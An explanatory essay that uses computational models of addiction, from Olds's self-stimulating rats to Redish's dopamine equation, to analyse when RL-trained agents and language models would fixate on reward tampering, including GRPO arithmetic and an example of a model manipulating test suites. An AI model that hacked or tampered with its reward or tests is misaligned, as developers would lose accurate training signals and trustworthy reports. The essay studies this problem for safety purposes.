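# What computational models of addiction predict about reward tampering in learning agents

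## Reward channels, learning signals and the argument from addiction

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by scoring what it does. Some process judges the agent's actions and turns each judgement into a number, the reward, and a learning rule makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. An agent tampers with its reward when it raises this number by interfering with the scoring instead of doing the task. Addictive drugs similarly act on the brain's machinery for learning from reward. Researchers in computational psychiatry, which describes mental disorders with mathematical models of learning and decision, have built simulated learners that come to choose a drug too often, keep choosing it despite bad consequences and return to it after stopping. They can use the equations of such a model to work out the conditions under which its learner goes wrong, then check whether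 the training of artificial agents meets those conditions.

### The rats at the lever

Around 1953 James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, aimed an electrode at the part of a rat's midbrain that controls sleep, but missed. Thompson's *James Olds* (1999) recounts that the rat kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received a brief current. Olds could soon steer it almost anywhere by rewarding each step in the right direction with a small shock. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze, with mash in both arms and the current halfway down the right-hand arm. The rat ran to the halfway point, stopped and never went on to the food. Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) was the first full paper on the effect.

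*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews later experiments in which rats could press a pedal to stimulate their own brains. Without current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the box's only opening, and at most five times an hour after that. Rats with an electrode in the back of the hypothalamus commonly pressed it about 5,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach another pedal, tolerating far more painful shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would tolerate for a meal.

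Retellings tend to omit how much the behaviour depended on where the electrode was placed. A rat with its electrode farther forward, in the septal area, became sated. It pressed the pedal 1,000 times when it had access for one hour a day, and only 1,000 times in total when it had access for all 24. The behaviour was also easy to stop. When Olds cut the current in the first lever test, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single shock delivered without a press started it pressing again.

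The effect does not require pleasure either. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, distinguishes reward from reinforcement, which is any mechanism that makes an agent more likely to return to an action. Redish notes that human patients with such electrodes did not always find the most reinforcing stimulation the most pleasant. This makes the comparison with machines easier, since only reinforcement has to be present in both. The term "wirehead" comes from a 1969 novella by Larry Niven, where it refers to people who use a wire implanted in their heads. Writers on AI later adopted "wireheading" for a system that seizes its own reward signal.

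### Value and prediction error

In the standard description of reinforcement learning, a *state* is the situation the agent is in, an *action* is something it can do there, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities over them. The agent receives rewards as it acts. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 one step away counts as 9 now. The *value* of a state is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow from it.

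Temporal-difference learning is a method for getting those estimates right from experience. Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, give it in two lines, here in slightly simpler notation:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

V(current state) ← V(current state) + αδ

The *prediction error* δ is the reward r plus the discounted value of the state the agent has reached, minus the value it had predicted. The learning rate α sets how much each error changes the estimate.

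In a two-state example, a light comes on, and then a food tray opens and delivers a reward of 10, which ends the trial. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, with both state values starting at 0.

| Trial | Error at the light | Value of the light afterwards | Error at the tray | Value of the tray afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
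| 4 | 3.38 | 6.19 | 1.25 | 9.38 |
| after many | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

On the first trial, the agent learns nothing about the light, because the tray it leads to has no value yet. On the second, the tray is worth 5, so the error at the light is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. In this way, value spreads backwards from the food to whatever reliably comes before it. Once the estimates are right, both errors are zero even though the food still arrives. If the food then fails to arrive, the error at the tray is 0 − 10 = −10, and the tray's value falls to 5 after one trial.

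In the account that Seriès reproduces in *Examples of Reinforcement Learning Models applied to Computational Psychiatry*, learning stops when the value function predicts the reward correctly, because the prediction error is then zero. Redish illustrates this with a soda machine. Someone who pays and gets the expected soda enjoys it as much as before but has nothing to learn about the machine. The drug in Redish's 2004 model of addiction causes harm by keeping the error above zero however well the learner predicts.

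Neuroscientists took an interest in this algorithm because midbrain dopamine neurons in monkeys and rodents behave much like δ. They fire at an unexpected reward early in training, and later at the cue that predicts it. But Liebenow and colleagues point out that, in humans, nobody had yet shown the signals to be temporal-difference errors rather than another kind of reward prediction error. They also doubt that neurons with a low resting rate can register how bad an outcome was, since a firing rate cannot fall below zero. Artificial learners can represent negative errors without this limit, so an addiction model that relies on weak learning from punishment may describe a limit of brains that software lacks.

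*Computational models of behavioral addictions* (Kato, Shimomura and colleagues, 2022) describes *model-free* learners, which update the values of states and actions directly from prediction errors, and *model-based* learners, which plan with an internal model of what leads to what. Model-free learning takes little computation and adjusts slowly when the world changes, which is why many theorists identify it with habit. Model-based learning takes more computation but adapts as soon as the internal model does.

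### How language models learn from reward

A language model first learns to predict text, with no reward involved. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The action is the next token (a word or a piece of one) or, for a model that works with tools, a command. The policy is the model itself. The reward may come from a reward model, which is a second network fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. It may also come from an automatic check, such as running software tests or comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known one.

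Most of this training adjusts the policy directly, by *policy-gradient* methods. The model samples an answer, the answer receives a reward R, and the training program changes the model's weights θ by

Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(answer given prompt), where A = R − b.

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more probable. The *baseline* b is the expected score, and the *advantage* A is the answer's score minus the baseline. The update makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

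In one common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline is their average score. Suppose it writes eight programs, and the two that pass the tests score 1 while the other six score 0. The baseline is 0.25, so each passing program gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. If training continues until all eight pass, the baseline is 1 and every advantage is 0. The baseline therefore works much like the prediction in temporal-difference learning, and other versions do use a learned value function as the baseline. But the group version keeps no value estimate, so results proved for learners with value estimates do not automatically apply to it. An answer the model never samples gets no advantage, however much reward it would have earned.

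The *reward channel* is the path from a judgement of the behaviour to the number R. In the example, it includes the test suite, the program that runs it, the files it reads and the code that records the score. When the reward comes from people's preferences, the channel includes the people, their comparisons and the reward model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a reward model that outputs a single number does not capture how uncertain human preferences are, and that a policy can exploit the regions where the reward model is confident but wrong.

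A rat at a lever keeps learning from each press, whereas a deployed language model usually receives no reward and its weights don't change. This difference affects almost every comparison below. If such a model manipulates a test suite in a customer's project, earlier training produced that disposition, and the model receives no reward for doing so now. Withholding reward stopped Olds's rat after seven presses, but that treatment has no counterpart after a model's release, because it changes behaviour only in a learner that is still learning.

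### Hacking, tampering and the perfect learner

*Reward hacking* means earning high recorded reward in any way that doesn't do what the designers intended. For example, a model that writes long, flattering answers because raters prefer them is hacking its reward. *Reward tampering* is a narrower term. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) limits it to cases in which the agent improperly influences the reward process itself, which excludes merely gaming a badly written reward function.

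They divide tampering into two kinds. In *reward-function tampering*, the agent alters the mechanism that converts information into reward, or the feedback that trains that mechanism. Their real example is Olds and Milner's rats. Another example is partly real: in some versions of Super Mario, certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code, which a capable enough agent could use to set its own score. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the reward function intact but corrupts the information it reads. For example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. Both kinds produce a *corrupted reward*, a recorded reward that differs from the one the designers meant to give.

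The boundary between tampering and ordinary work depends on a judgement about which part of the world counts as the reward function. Everitt and colleagues say that a bare mathematical description of states and rewards does not distinguish the two. For language models the judgement can be difficult. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a case in which training on human feedback reinforces a bias, such as brand promotion, because the bias occurs together with qualities that make an answer good. The paper separates this from reward tampering because the manipulation of the reward function serves the unwanted behaviour rather than the maximisation of reward. The model need not be aware that it is being trained.

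Everitt and colleagues also describe a small gridworld in which better learning would not prevent tampering. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the function to +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. Two other squares let the agent flip the signs of those rewards itself. The best policy for an agent that maximises observed reward is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, this can yield 3 per time step, compared with 1 for doing the job as intended. This is *reward-optimal tampering*, which involves no mistake by the agent. A perfect learner would also tamper, and a weaker one might not do so only because it failed to find the strategy.

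The remedy in such a case is to change what the agent maximises. One type of agent evaluates future states with its current reward function, even if that function later changes, and plans as if no change would affect its later choices. In the gridworld, this agent ignores the two squares, but it does not avoid the user either, so it ends up gathering diamonds. A similar agent that accounts for how a new reward function would redirect its later actions avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

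Gambling is a contrasting case. Kato and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Redish and co-workers in which a simulated player has a big win and then a run of losses, and comes to treat one slot machine as two situations, one associated with winning and one with losing. The losses lower the value of the losing situation only, so the winning one keeps its high value and the player keeps coming back. If the machine returns 90 coins for every 100 staked, the player would have more coins by walking away, so it is doing badly by the same reward it is learning from. This is a *learning failure* that a better learner would not show.

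Learning failures and reward-optimal tampering can look alike from outside, since both may involve *fixation*, the continued choice of a corrupted source of reward when an available alternative would better serve the designers' aim. They call for opposite responses, because improving the learner should reduce learning failures but may well make reward-optimal tampering more common. Some models of addiction describe a failure of learning, and others describe optimal choice. In Becker and Murphy's 1988 model of "rational addiction", for instance, the user always makes the choice of highest value, and becomes addicted because the drug grows more valuable the more of it the user takes. Developers can often tell which of the two has occurred in a training run, unlike researchers studying rats, because they have a record of the rewards and can compare the exploit with the alternative.

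### The argument and its weak premise

The argument from addiction to artificial agents has a simple form:

1. A formal model of a learner fixates when condition C holds.
2. That model fits the data on addiction.
3. Condition C occurs when developers train agents by reinforcement learning.

Therefore developers should expect fixation in that training.

C has to include the learning rule as well as the circumstances. If the derivation in premise 1 depends on a stored value that grows without limit, premise 3 is false for a training method that stores no values, even if its reward channel closely resembles a drug.

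Premises 1 and 3 are enough to show that a program built with the model's update rule will fixate under condition C, and anyone can check this by running the program. The result would hold even if premise 2 were false and animals did not behave as the model requires, but the argument would lose its support from addiction. Real training meets C only approximately. If the model had held up in brains, which are messier than its equations, that would give some reason to think the prediction survives approximation. Refuting the model would remove that reason, along with the justification for borrowing findings that lie outside the equations, such as how often a treated animal relapses.

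The evidence for premise 2 is uneven. Redish reports that most rats behaved contrary to the 2004 model's predictions, while a subset of heavy responders to nicotine behaved as predicted. The models that produce addiction-like behaviour without any drug look the easiest to carry over to software, but Kato and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no purpose-built experiment had yet tested those models' mechanisms directly.

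The models describe different faults, so a verdict on one does not settle the others. Redish, Jensen and Johnson proposed in 2008 that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, each a distinct vulnerability in how brains make decisions. A drug might inflate the learning signal or speed up the shift from planning to habit. A person might plan well but from a false belief, like a teenager who thinks that smoking impresses people, or might discount the future so steeply that later harm hardly counts. The vulnerabilities at work differ between individuals, so treatment should differ too. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008), their reply to commentators, reports general agreement that the theory offers a framework for addiction and its treatment, but acknowledges that more work must show whether the taxonomy helps to identify and treat particular groups of patients.

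Under this proposal, each vulnerability has its own condition C. A training method for artificial agents can meet one condition without meeting the others, so each model needs to be checked separately. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* treats the popular picture of a hot, impulsive system overpowering a cool, rational one as only one of the possible failures. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* sets out a simpler rival view, the behavioural-economic position that the core of dependence is how much the drug is worth compared with the available alternatives. Most other theories add a second process that overrides or adds to ordinary reward learning. If the economic view is right, a designer could prevent some fixation by making the alternatives more rewarding, without repairing anything in the learner.

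## Prediction errors that learning cannot cancel

In the light and food tray example, the error at the tray shrank to zero as the agent learned to expect the food. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) proposed that drugs such as cocaine prevent this by raising dopamine chemically, whatever the brain had predicted. If dopamine carries the prediction error, even the thousandth dose produces a positive error, and the learner keeps raising its estimate of the drug's value. This is a *non-compensable error*, a positive prediction error that no change in the learner's predictions can bring to zero.

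### An error with a floor

Redish replaces the usual formula for the error with

δ = max{γ[R + V(next state)] − V(current state) + D, D}

R is the ordinary rewarding effect of the drug, and D is the dopamine surge it directly causes. The first expression in the braces is the usual error plus D. The second is a floor, so the error on receiving the drug never falls below D. For natural rewards D is 0, and Redish says the rule then becomes ordinary temporal-difference learning. Taken literally, the formula would also rule out negative errors for natural rewards, so the floor has to apply only to drugs.

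Adding D would do little harm without the floor. Redish's simulations used R = 1 and D = 0.025. The table gives the value of the state that leads to the reward under three rules. It assumes that the trial ends when the drug arrives, with no discounting and a learning rate of 0.1 (chosen here for illustration).

| Rule | After 36 visits | After 436 visits | After 1,236 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural reward of 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
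| D added, no floor | 1.00 | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| D added, with the floor | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

For the first 36 visits, the three learners are almost indistinguishable. If D is only added, value rises to 1.025, where the prediction includes the surge and the error is zero. With the floor, the error stays at 0.025 once value has passed 1, so each further visit adds 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025. About 400 visits later, the learner values the drug more than a rival reward of 2, although the drug's ordinary reward is still 1.

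The drug takes over gradually. Redish's agent chooses actions in proportion to the values they lead to, so when the alternative is worth 2, it takes the drug a third of the time if the drug's value is 1, half the time if it is 2 and two thirds of the time if it is 4. A large enough alternative can still outweigh the drug at any stage, but the value required keeps rising. Early use comes from R, since the drug is rewarding from the start, and compulsion comes later from the slow accumulation of D. The model therefore produces a progression from casual use to addiction without assuming that the drug's effect on dopamine grows.

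Redish also attached a price to each choice. As the price rose, the number of choices, relative to the number at no cost, fell with a slope of −1.5 for natural rewards and −0.8 for the drug, so a price increase of 0.1 removed about 15% of the natural choices and 8% of the drug choices. The cost is fixed while the drug's value keeps rising, so the model predicts that users become less sensitive to price the longer they use. It also predicts that paying people to abstain works best early on. By Redish's account, Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction instead predicts that demand for drugs responds to cost much as demand for natural rewards does. *Supply of a nondrug substitute reduces escalated heroin consumption* reports a result that fits Redish's prediction. Rats with six hours of daily access to heroin escalated their intake, and afterwards price affected their consumption less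 than it affected that of rats with one hour. Any theory in which long use makes the drug more valuable would predict the same, so the result is not specific evidence for a floor on the prediction error.

The equation handles punishment less well. Suppose a shock worth −5 arrives with the first dose. The first expression in the braces is 1 − 5 + 0.025 = −3.975, the floor replaces it with +0.025, and the learner ends up valuing the drug slightly more. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, object that this contradicts evidence that rats ignore harmful consequences only after prolonged drug use. A penalty at an earlier step, where D is zero, is not subject to the floor and can still deter the learner.

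Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that any value in a brain grows without bound, and tried a version with tolerance. This version multiplies every R and every D by 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of doses so far. All values then stay finite, and Redish reports similar behaviour otherwise, probably because the drug still overtakes its rival. With the numbers above, the drug's value levels off at about 1. The rival reward, originally worth 2, fades with every dose and falls below the drug's value after about 80 doses, provided that the agent samples it often enough to notice. The drug's own reward fades just as fast, but the floor stops the learner from lowering the drug's value. Fixation in the model therefore depends on the floor and doesn't require unlimited growth, which the floor produces only when nothing else limits the values.

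### Blocking and the smaller dose

Redish concluded from the equation that cocaine and other addictive drugs should not show blocking, an effect Kamin described in 1969. In a blocking experiment, an animal first learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the same food. When the light later appears alone, the animal responds to it weakly or not at all. Prediction errors can explain this result, because the tone already predicts the food, so the error is zero and the light gains no value. A drug that always produces an error of at least D should give the light value anyway.

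*Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested for blocking in rats that gave themselves cocaine, by measuring whether a cue revived drug-seeking. Cocaine showed blocking, as a natural reward would.

Defenders of the model have two replies. The first is that cocaine may be the wrong drug for the test. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, point out that cocaine slows the removal of dopamine that neurons have already released. It tends to reduce the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas the error signal is a brief burst of firing. Nicotine does increase such bursts, so it is arguably a better choice. But Redish built the model on assumptions about cocaine, so excluding cocaine would be a large concession.

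The other reply is that the predicted effect may be so small that an experiment could easily miss it and report ordinary blocking. With D = 0.025 and a learning rate of 0.1, sixty pairings of the drug with the tone and light together would raise the light's value by only 0.15, while the value of an unblocked light would approach 1. The theory predicts that blocking disappears altogether only if D is large relative to R, and it does not specify how large D is for a real drug.

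The size of D matters much less in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (Marks, Kearns and colleagues, 2010). As Redish describes the experiment in the 2021 review, rats learned to press two levers that delivered the same dose of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. If both levers have reached a value of 1 and the smaller dose has an R of 0.5, an ordinary learner has an error of −0.5 and lowers the value of the remaining lever. In Redish's model the error is +D, however small D is, so the remaining lever should become more attractive than the removed one, which the rats last pressed at the full dose. The rats' behaviour did not fit the model. Since the floor alone generates this prediction, the result counts against the floor, which is the part of the equation that produces fixation.

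Jaffe and colleagues then ran the blocking test with nicotine, using 134 male rats. Half the rats received a light or a tone paired with a reward, either food pellets or an infusion of nicotine, in ten daily sessions of fifteen presentations each. The other half received the same cue and reward at separate times. Over four more days, a second cue accompanied every reward. The experimenters then gave the rats two levers, one of which switched on a cue, and measured the share of presses on that lever. A share of 0.5 means the rat had no interest in the cue.

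| Reward | First cue previously paired with reward? | Share of presses for the second cue |
|---|---|---|
| Food | No | 0.69 |
| Food | Yes | 0.59 |
| Nicotine | No | 0.55 |
| Nicotine | Yes | 0.57 |

With food, the rats showed blocking, meaning that those that already had a good predictor learned less about the second cue. With nicotine, there was no such difference, which Jaffe and colleagues take as support for Redish. However, neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue reliably more than chance. If rats learn nothing about a cue even when no other cue competes with it, the experiment cannot show whether competition would have blocked the learning. For the same reason, the data don't fully support Redish's later summary that most of the rats showed normal blocking for nicotine.

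The stronger claim concerns the seven rats that had pressed most for the first nicotine cue. Their share of presses fell from 0.91 for the first cue to 0.74 for the second, which was not a statistically significant drop. Among eight food rats selected in the same way, it fell significantly, from 0.92 to 0.66. But the nicotine result had a p-value of about 0.08, and with seven animals a real drop could easily miss the usual threshold of 0.05. Selecting rats for an extreme first score also makes some decline likely in both groups, whatever they learned. The experiment therefore adds little support for the idea that a minority of users have runaway valuations, though that idea may well be right, and Redish cites other evidence for such a subgroup, including rats that will endure a shock to reach cocaine.

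### What dopamine neurons do

The failures above could mean that an imposed error does not drive learning as the equation assumes, or that drugs do not impose such an error. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested the first possibility without drugs. They made rats' dopamine neurons responsive to light, so that an implanted optical fibre could trigger bursts of firing at chosen moments.

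The rats first learned that a sound predicted sugar water. The experimenters then presented the sound together with a visual cue before the same sugar water, which normally produces blocking. When they stimulated the neurons for one second at each delivery, the rats later responded to the visual cue on its own, at least on the first test trial. Rats that received the same stimulation between trials did not, and neither did rats without the light-sensitive protein. In a second experiment, the experimenters replaced the sugar water with plain water. Control rats soon lost interest, but stimulated rats kept going to the port. A day later, with the stimulation off, they still reached it faster than the controls. Stimulation did not make rats prefer one flavour of sugar water to another, so it does not seem to have worked by making the reward better.

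An artificial burst at an expected reward therefore unblocks learning and weakens the response to a reduced reward, the two effects that Redish's equation requires. The remaining doubt is whether drugs produce a burst like this with every dose, and for how long.

Early evidence from rats seemed to support the model. The model implies two dopamine surges in an experienced user, one at the cue that predicts the drug and one at the drug, whereas a natural reward should leave only the surge at the cue. Redish cites measurements from 2003 in which both a cocaine-paired signal and the cocaine raised dopamine. A 2009 study located the cue's surge in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the dopamine signal, and the drug's surge in its shell. *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addiction, describes the human tests as more equivocal.

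Volkow et al. (2019), in *The neuroscience of drug reward and addiction*, report that the drug raises dopamine less in people who are already addicted. They suggest that users may take more to make up the gap between the reward that cues lead them to expect and the one they get. A reward smaller than expected is a negative prediction error, whereas Redish's equation requires a positive one on every dose.

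Ordinary rewards also produce weaker signals after long drug use. Takahashi and co-workers recorded dopamine neurons in rats that had previously given themselves cocaine (US National Institute on Drug Abuse, *Featured Paper of the Month*, 2019). The neurons responded less strongly, and with poorer timing, to an unexpected reward. They also failed to reduce their firing when an expected reward did not come. That second fault could sustain a bad habit by itself, because a learner without negative prediction errors does not lower its value estimates. It differs from the fault in Redish's model, where the drug pushes value up, because here the correction that should bring value down is missing.

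*Reduced neural encoding of utility prediction errors in cocaine addiction* (Konova et al., 2023) reports a similar finding in people, based on brain scans of long-term cocaine users and matched controls during simple gambles. The users showed smaller prediction errors in the ventral striatum, a target of the dopamine neurons. The difference came from a weaker response to the reward received, since expectations reduced the signal equally in both groups. Rutgers' *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles* adds that the users had taken cocaine for 18 years on average, that the prizes were small sums of money, and that a single scan cannot show whether cocaine caused the difference. Neither this study nor the rat recordings measured prediction errors in response to a dose of the drug, so they do not test D directly, but they do contradict any general claim that the addicted brain produces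 too much prediction error.

Mice lacking dopamine still come to prefer cocaine, a finding that *Rethinking computational models of addiction* cites against models built on dopamine alone.

Some later models keep the drug-induced bias but stop value from growing without limit. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a reward threshold that rises with long use, and addresses blocking with cocaine. Keramati and Gutkin add a bias to the error but set no floor on it, in a learner that represents the same action at several levels, from an abstract plan down to individual movements. Each level learns partly from the value one level up, and the drug adds D at every transfer. Value therefore settles at every level, but D higher with each step down. With enough levels, the plan can have a negative value after punishment while the movements that carry it out still have a positive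 one. Blocking occurs after long training, because the value at every level stabilizes and the error there goes to zero.

Redish's equation fails as a general account of drug use, because most of the animals tested do not behave as if a dose could never be worse than expected. Steinberg and colleagues' result holds up best, showing that a positive error that occurs regardless of prediction produces misplaced learning in a real brain. For artificial agents, only the mathematical prediction remains, and whether it should worry developers depends on whether training ever prevents the error from falling below some minimum.

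### How ordinary tampering differs

Suppose an agent trained by temporal-difference learning finds a way to overwrite its score with 100, while the intended task earns 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first prediction error is 100, the tenth is about 39, and after 44 visits the error is below 1. The agent's value estimate levels off at 100. Learning can cancel the prediction error from this kind of tampered reward, however large the reward is, because the agent can learn to predict it like any other.

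The agent keeps tampering because the tampered score is 100 and honest work scores 1, so this is reward-optimal tampering. A simple analogue of the experiment by Marks and colleagues distinguishes it from tampering driven by an error that learning cannot cancel. If the developers cut the tampered score to 0.5, an ordinary learner that keeps visiting the exploit has a prediction error of −99.5 at first and needs about 50 visits to value the exploit below honest work. A learner with Redish's floor would value the exploit more after every visit.

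Where the corruption enters matters more than its size. Tampering with a test suite or a reward model changes the score before the training program subtracts anything from it, so the prediction can adjust to the change. A simple value learner can also compensate for corruption that enters after the subtraction, provided the corruption is simply added to the error. The learner updates its prediction from the corrupted error, so the predicted value rises by D and the error vanishes, as in the middle row of the first table.

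A lasting error can arise when the policy and the baseline learn from different signals. Suppose that a learned value function supplies the baseline and correctly predicts a score of 1 for every answer, but something adds 0.025 to the advantage of tampering answers before the policy update. The value function isn't trained on the addition, so it never adjusts, and each tampering answer the model samples is reinforced. A developer could cause this by adding a badly designed bonus to the advantages or by making a programming error. An agent could cause it only if it had write access to the training program's memory, which is much rarer than write access to a file of tests.

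Even this would not reproduce Redish's learner exactly, because a policy's probabilities cannot exceed 1. As tampering becomes nearly certain, the gradient of its log-probability shrinks towards zero, so each update has less effect. The probability of tampering levels off near 1, although the policy's weights may keep changing slowly.

### Missing and lagging baselines

A policy-gradient learner with no baseline comes closer to the addiction model, because a positive score always gives it a positive advantage, no matter how often it has received that score before. For example, suppose a learner can answer a prompt in two ways, each with probability one half. Tampering scores 1 and honest work scores 2, so tampering is worse even by the recorded reward. With one adjustable weight per answer and a learning rate of 1, three tampering samples in a row raise the probability of tampering from 50%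 to 73%, then 82%, then 87%. About 30% of runs begin this way. If the program subtracts a baseline of 1.5, the average score at the start, the first tampering sample has an advantage of −0.5 and lowers the probability of tampering to 38%.

On average, both versions push towards honest work, because subtracting a constant does not change the expected update. The harm comes from chance in a single run, when the model commits to one answer before comparing it with the other. A single sample of honest work would bring tampering back down from 87% to about 17%, so the outcome depends on whether the model ever takes one. In this learner, the chance of honest work after n tampering samples in a row is roughly 1/(2n), which falls slowly enough that the model eventually samples honest work. Under an update rule that raises the log-odds of tampering by a fixed amount each time, the chance shrinks exponentially,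 and some runs never sample honest work again.

This premature commitment is a learning failure that produces fixation. It happens because rewards are not compared with a baseline, and adding a standard one largely removes the problem. The same problem can arise when developers discard failed answers and train the model to imitate the rest, since each retained answer gets full weight no matter how often the model has already produced it.

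A lagging baseline produces a temporary version of this error. Suppose the baseline is a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards each new score, and the model's scores jump from 1 to 10 when it discovers an exploit. If the model tampers in every answer from then on, the advantages are 9, 8.1, 7.3 and so on, adding up to 90 as the baseline catches up. A jump to 100 would add up to 990. The baseline can eventually cancel the error, but advantages this large may commit the policy to tampering before then. Unlike in Redish's model, the damage depends on how large the corrupted reward is relative to earlier rewards.

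Q-learning overestimates value for a different reason. The agent stores a value for each action in each state, and estimates the future from the highest-valued action in the next state. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest will average about 1.5. The agent then passes the excess back to earlier states. With discounting, however, the excess is finite. For example, a bias of 0.1 at every step adds up to an overestimate of 0.9 when γ is 0.9. The excess also affects whichever actions the agent knows least about. Choosing an overrated action usually supplies the evidence that corrects the estimate, whereas in Redish's model each choice makes the overestimate worse. A neural network may correct the error slowly, because it extrapolates to actions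 that the agent rarely tries. But the error is unlikely to persist for an exploit that the agent uses all the time.

### Advantages within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for language models, uses the group baseline described earlier and then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This division has a surprising effect on tampering.

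Suppose that every honest answer scores a, every tampering answer scores a + c, and a share p of the group tampers. The group's average is a + pc, so a tampering answer beats it by (1 − p)c. The standard deviation is c√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the first by the second gives a tampering answer an advantage of

A = √((1 − p)/p)

and an honest answer gets −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of eight:

| Tampering answers | Advantage of each tampering answer | Advantage of each honest answer |
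|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The advantage does not depend on c, the size of the corrupted reward, so an exploit that raises the score from 1 to 1.1 gets the same reinforcement as one that raises it from 1 to a million. A cap on the maximum reward would limit the burst from a lagging baseline, but it makes no difference here as long as tampering still scores higher. Reinforcement depends instead on how rare tampering is within the group. It is strongest when only one answer tampers, and it increases with group size, so one tampering answer in a group of 64 gets an advantage of 7.9. Versions of the method that leave out the division keep the size of the reward, with an advantage of (1 − p)c.

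The size of the tampered reward still matters indirectly when honest answers differ in quality. Suppose three honest answers score 1, four score 0 and a single tampering answer scores 100. The tampering answer's advantage is again 2.65. The correct honest answers get −0.36 and the wrong ones −0.39, so training discourages good work almost as much as bad. A large exploit can therefore overwhelm the training signal for the intended task in every group where it appears.

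Redish's learner and this one may both end up choosing the corrupted source every time, but only in Redish's model does that choice keep being reinforced. The prediction error there persists and the drug's value keeps rising, so the drug becomes steadily harder to displace. Under GRPO, the reinforcement of each tampering answer weakens as tampering spreads, and it reaches zero when all eight answers tamper. At that point the reward neither strengthens the behaviour nor pushes the policy back towards honest work. Some developers add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which can pull the policy back that way, but the penalty does not depend on which answers were honest.

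Repairing the reward channel may not provide a correction either. If tampering now scores 0 and all eight answers still tamper, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. The temporal-difference learner above would have a large negative error the first time the reward was withdrawn, and would start to lower the exploit's value. The GRPO-trained model receives no correction from that prompt until one of its samples does something else and scores higher. That single answer then gets the full advantage of 2.65.

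## Large early rewards and delayed costs

An agent that overwrites its score with 100 and ignores a task worth 1 has learned both values correctly. Economists explain some addictions similarly. In their models, users know a drug's immediate benefits and later harms, and take it because they judge that the benefits outweigh the harms. Whether such a learner fixates depends on the size and timing of the benefits and harms, and on how heavily it discounts later ones.

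### Addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, call people rational if they follow a consistent plan to maximise utility over time, even a plan that gives the future very little weight. Utility at each moment depends on current consumption c of the addictive good, on other goods, and on a stock S left behind by past consumption. The stock changes at the rate

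dS/dt = c − wS

where w is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. For a harmful drug, a larger stock lowers utility, so the same dose is less satisfying after a long history of use. A larger stock also raises the benefit of taking a dose over going without, which is the model's version of reinforcement. Together these produce withdrawal, because a heavy user who stops still carries the harm but no longer has the dose that offset it.

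Reinforcement alone does not hook a planner, who also sees that each dose adds to later harm. With quadratic utility, past use increases present use only if

(ρ + 2w)g > h

ρ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, g is how much the stock raises the benefit of another dose, and h is how fast the harm from additional stock grows. If w = 0.2 and g = 1, the condition holds for any h below 0.45 when ρ is 0.05, and for any h below 0.9 when ρ is 0.5. Impatient people can therefore become addicted to more things, but the condition can hold even without discounting.

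When the effect is strong enough, the model has a threshold stock, below which consumption falls to zero over time and above which it climbs, perhaps to a high and stable level. A temporary shock can push someone across this threshold. Becker and Murphy's example is a soldier who uses heroin under the stress of Vietnam and builds up enough stock to stay addicted at home, although most veterans did stop. They also argue that strong addictions end only through abrupt abstinence, since a little consumption now makes a lot worthwhile later.

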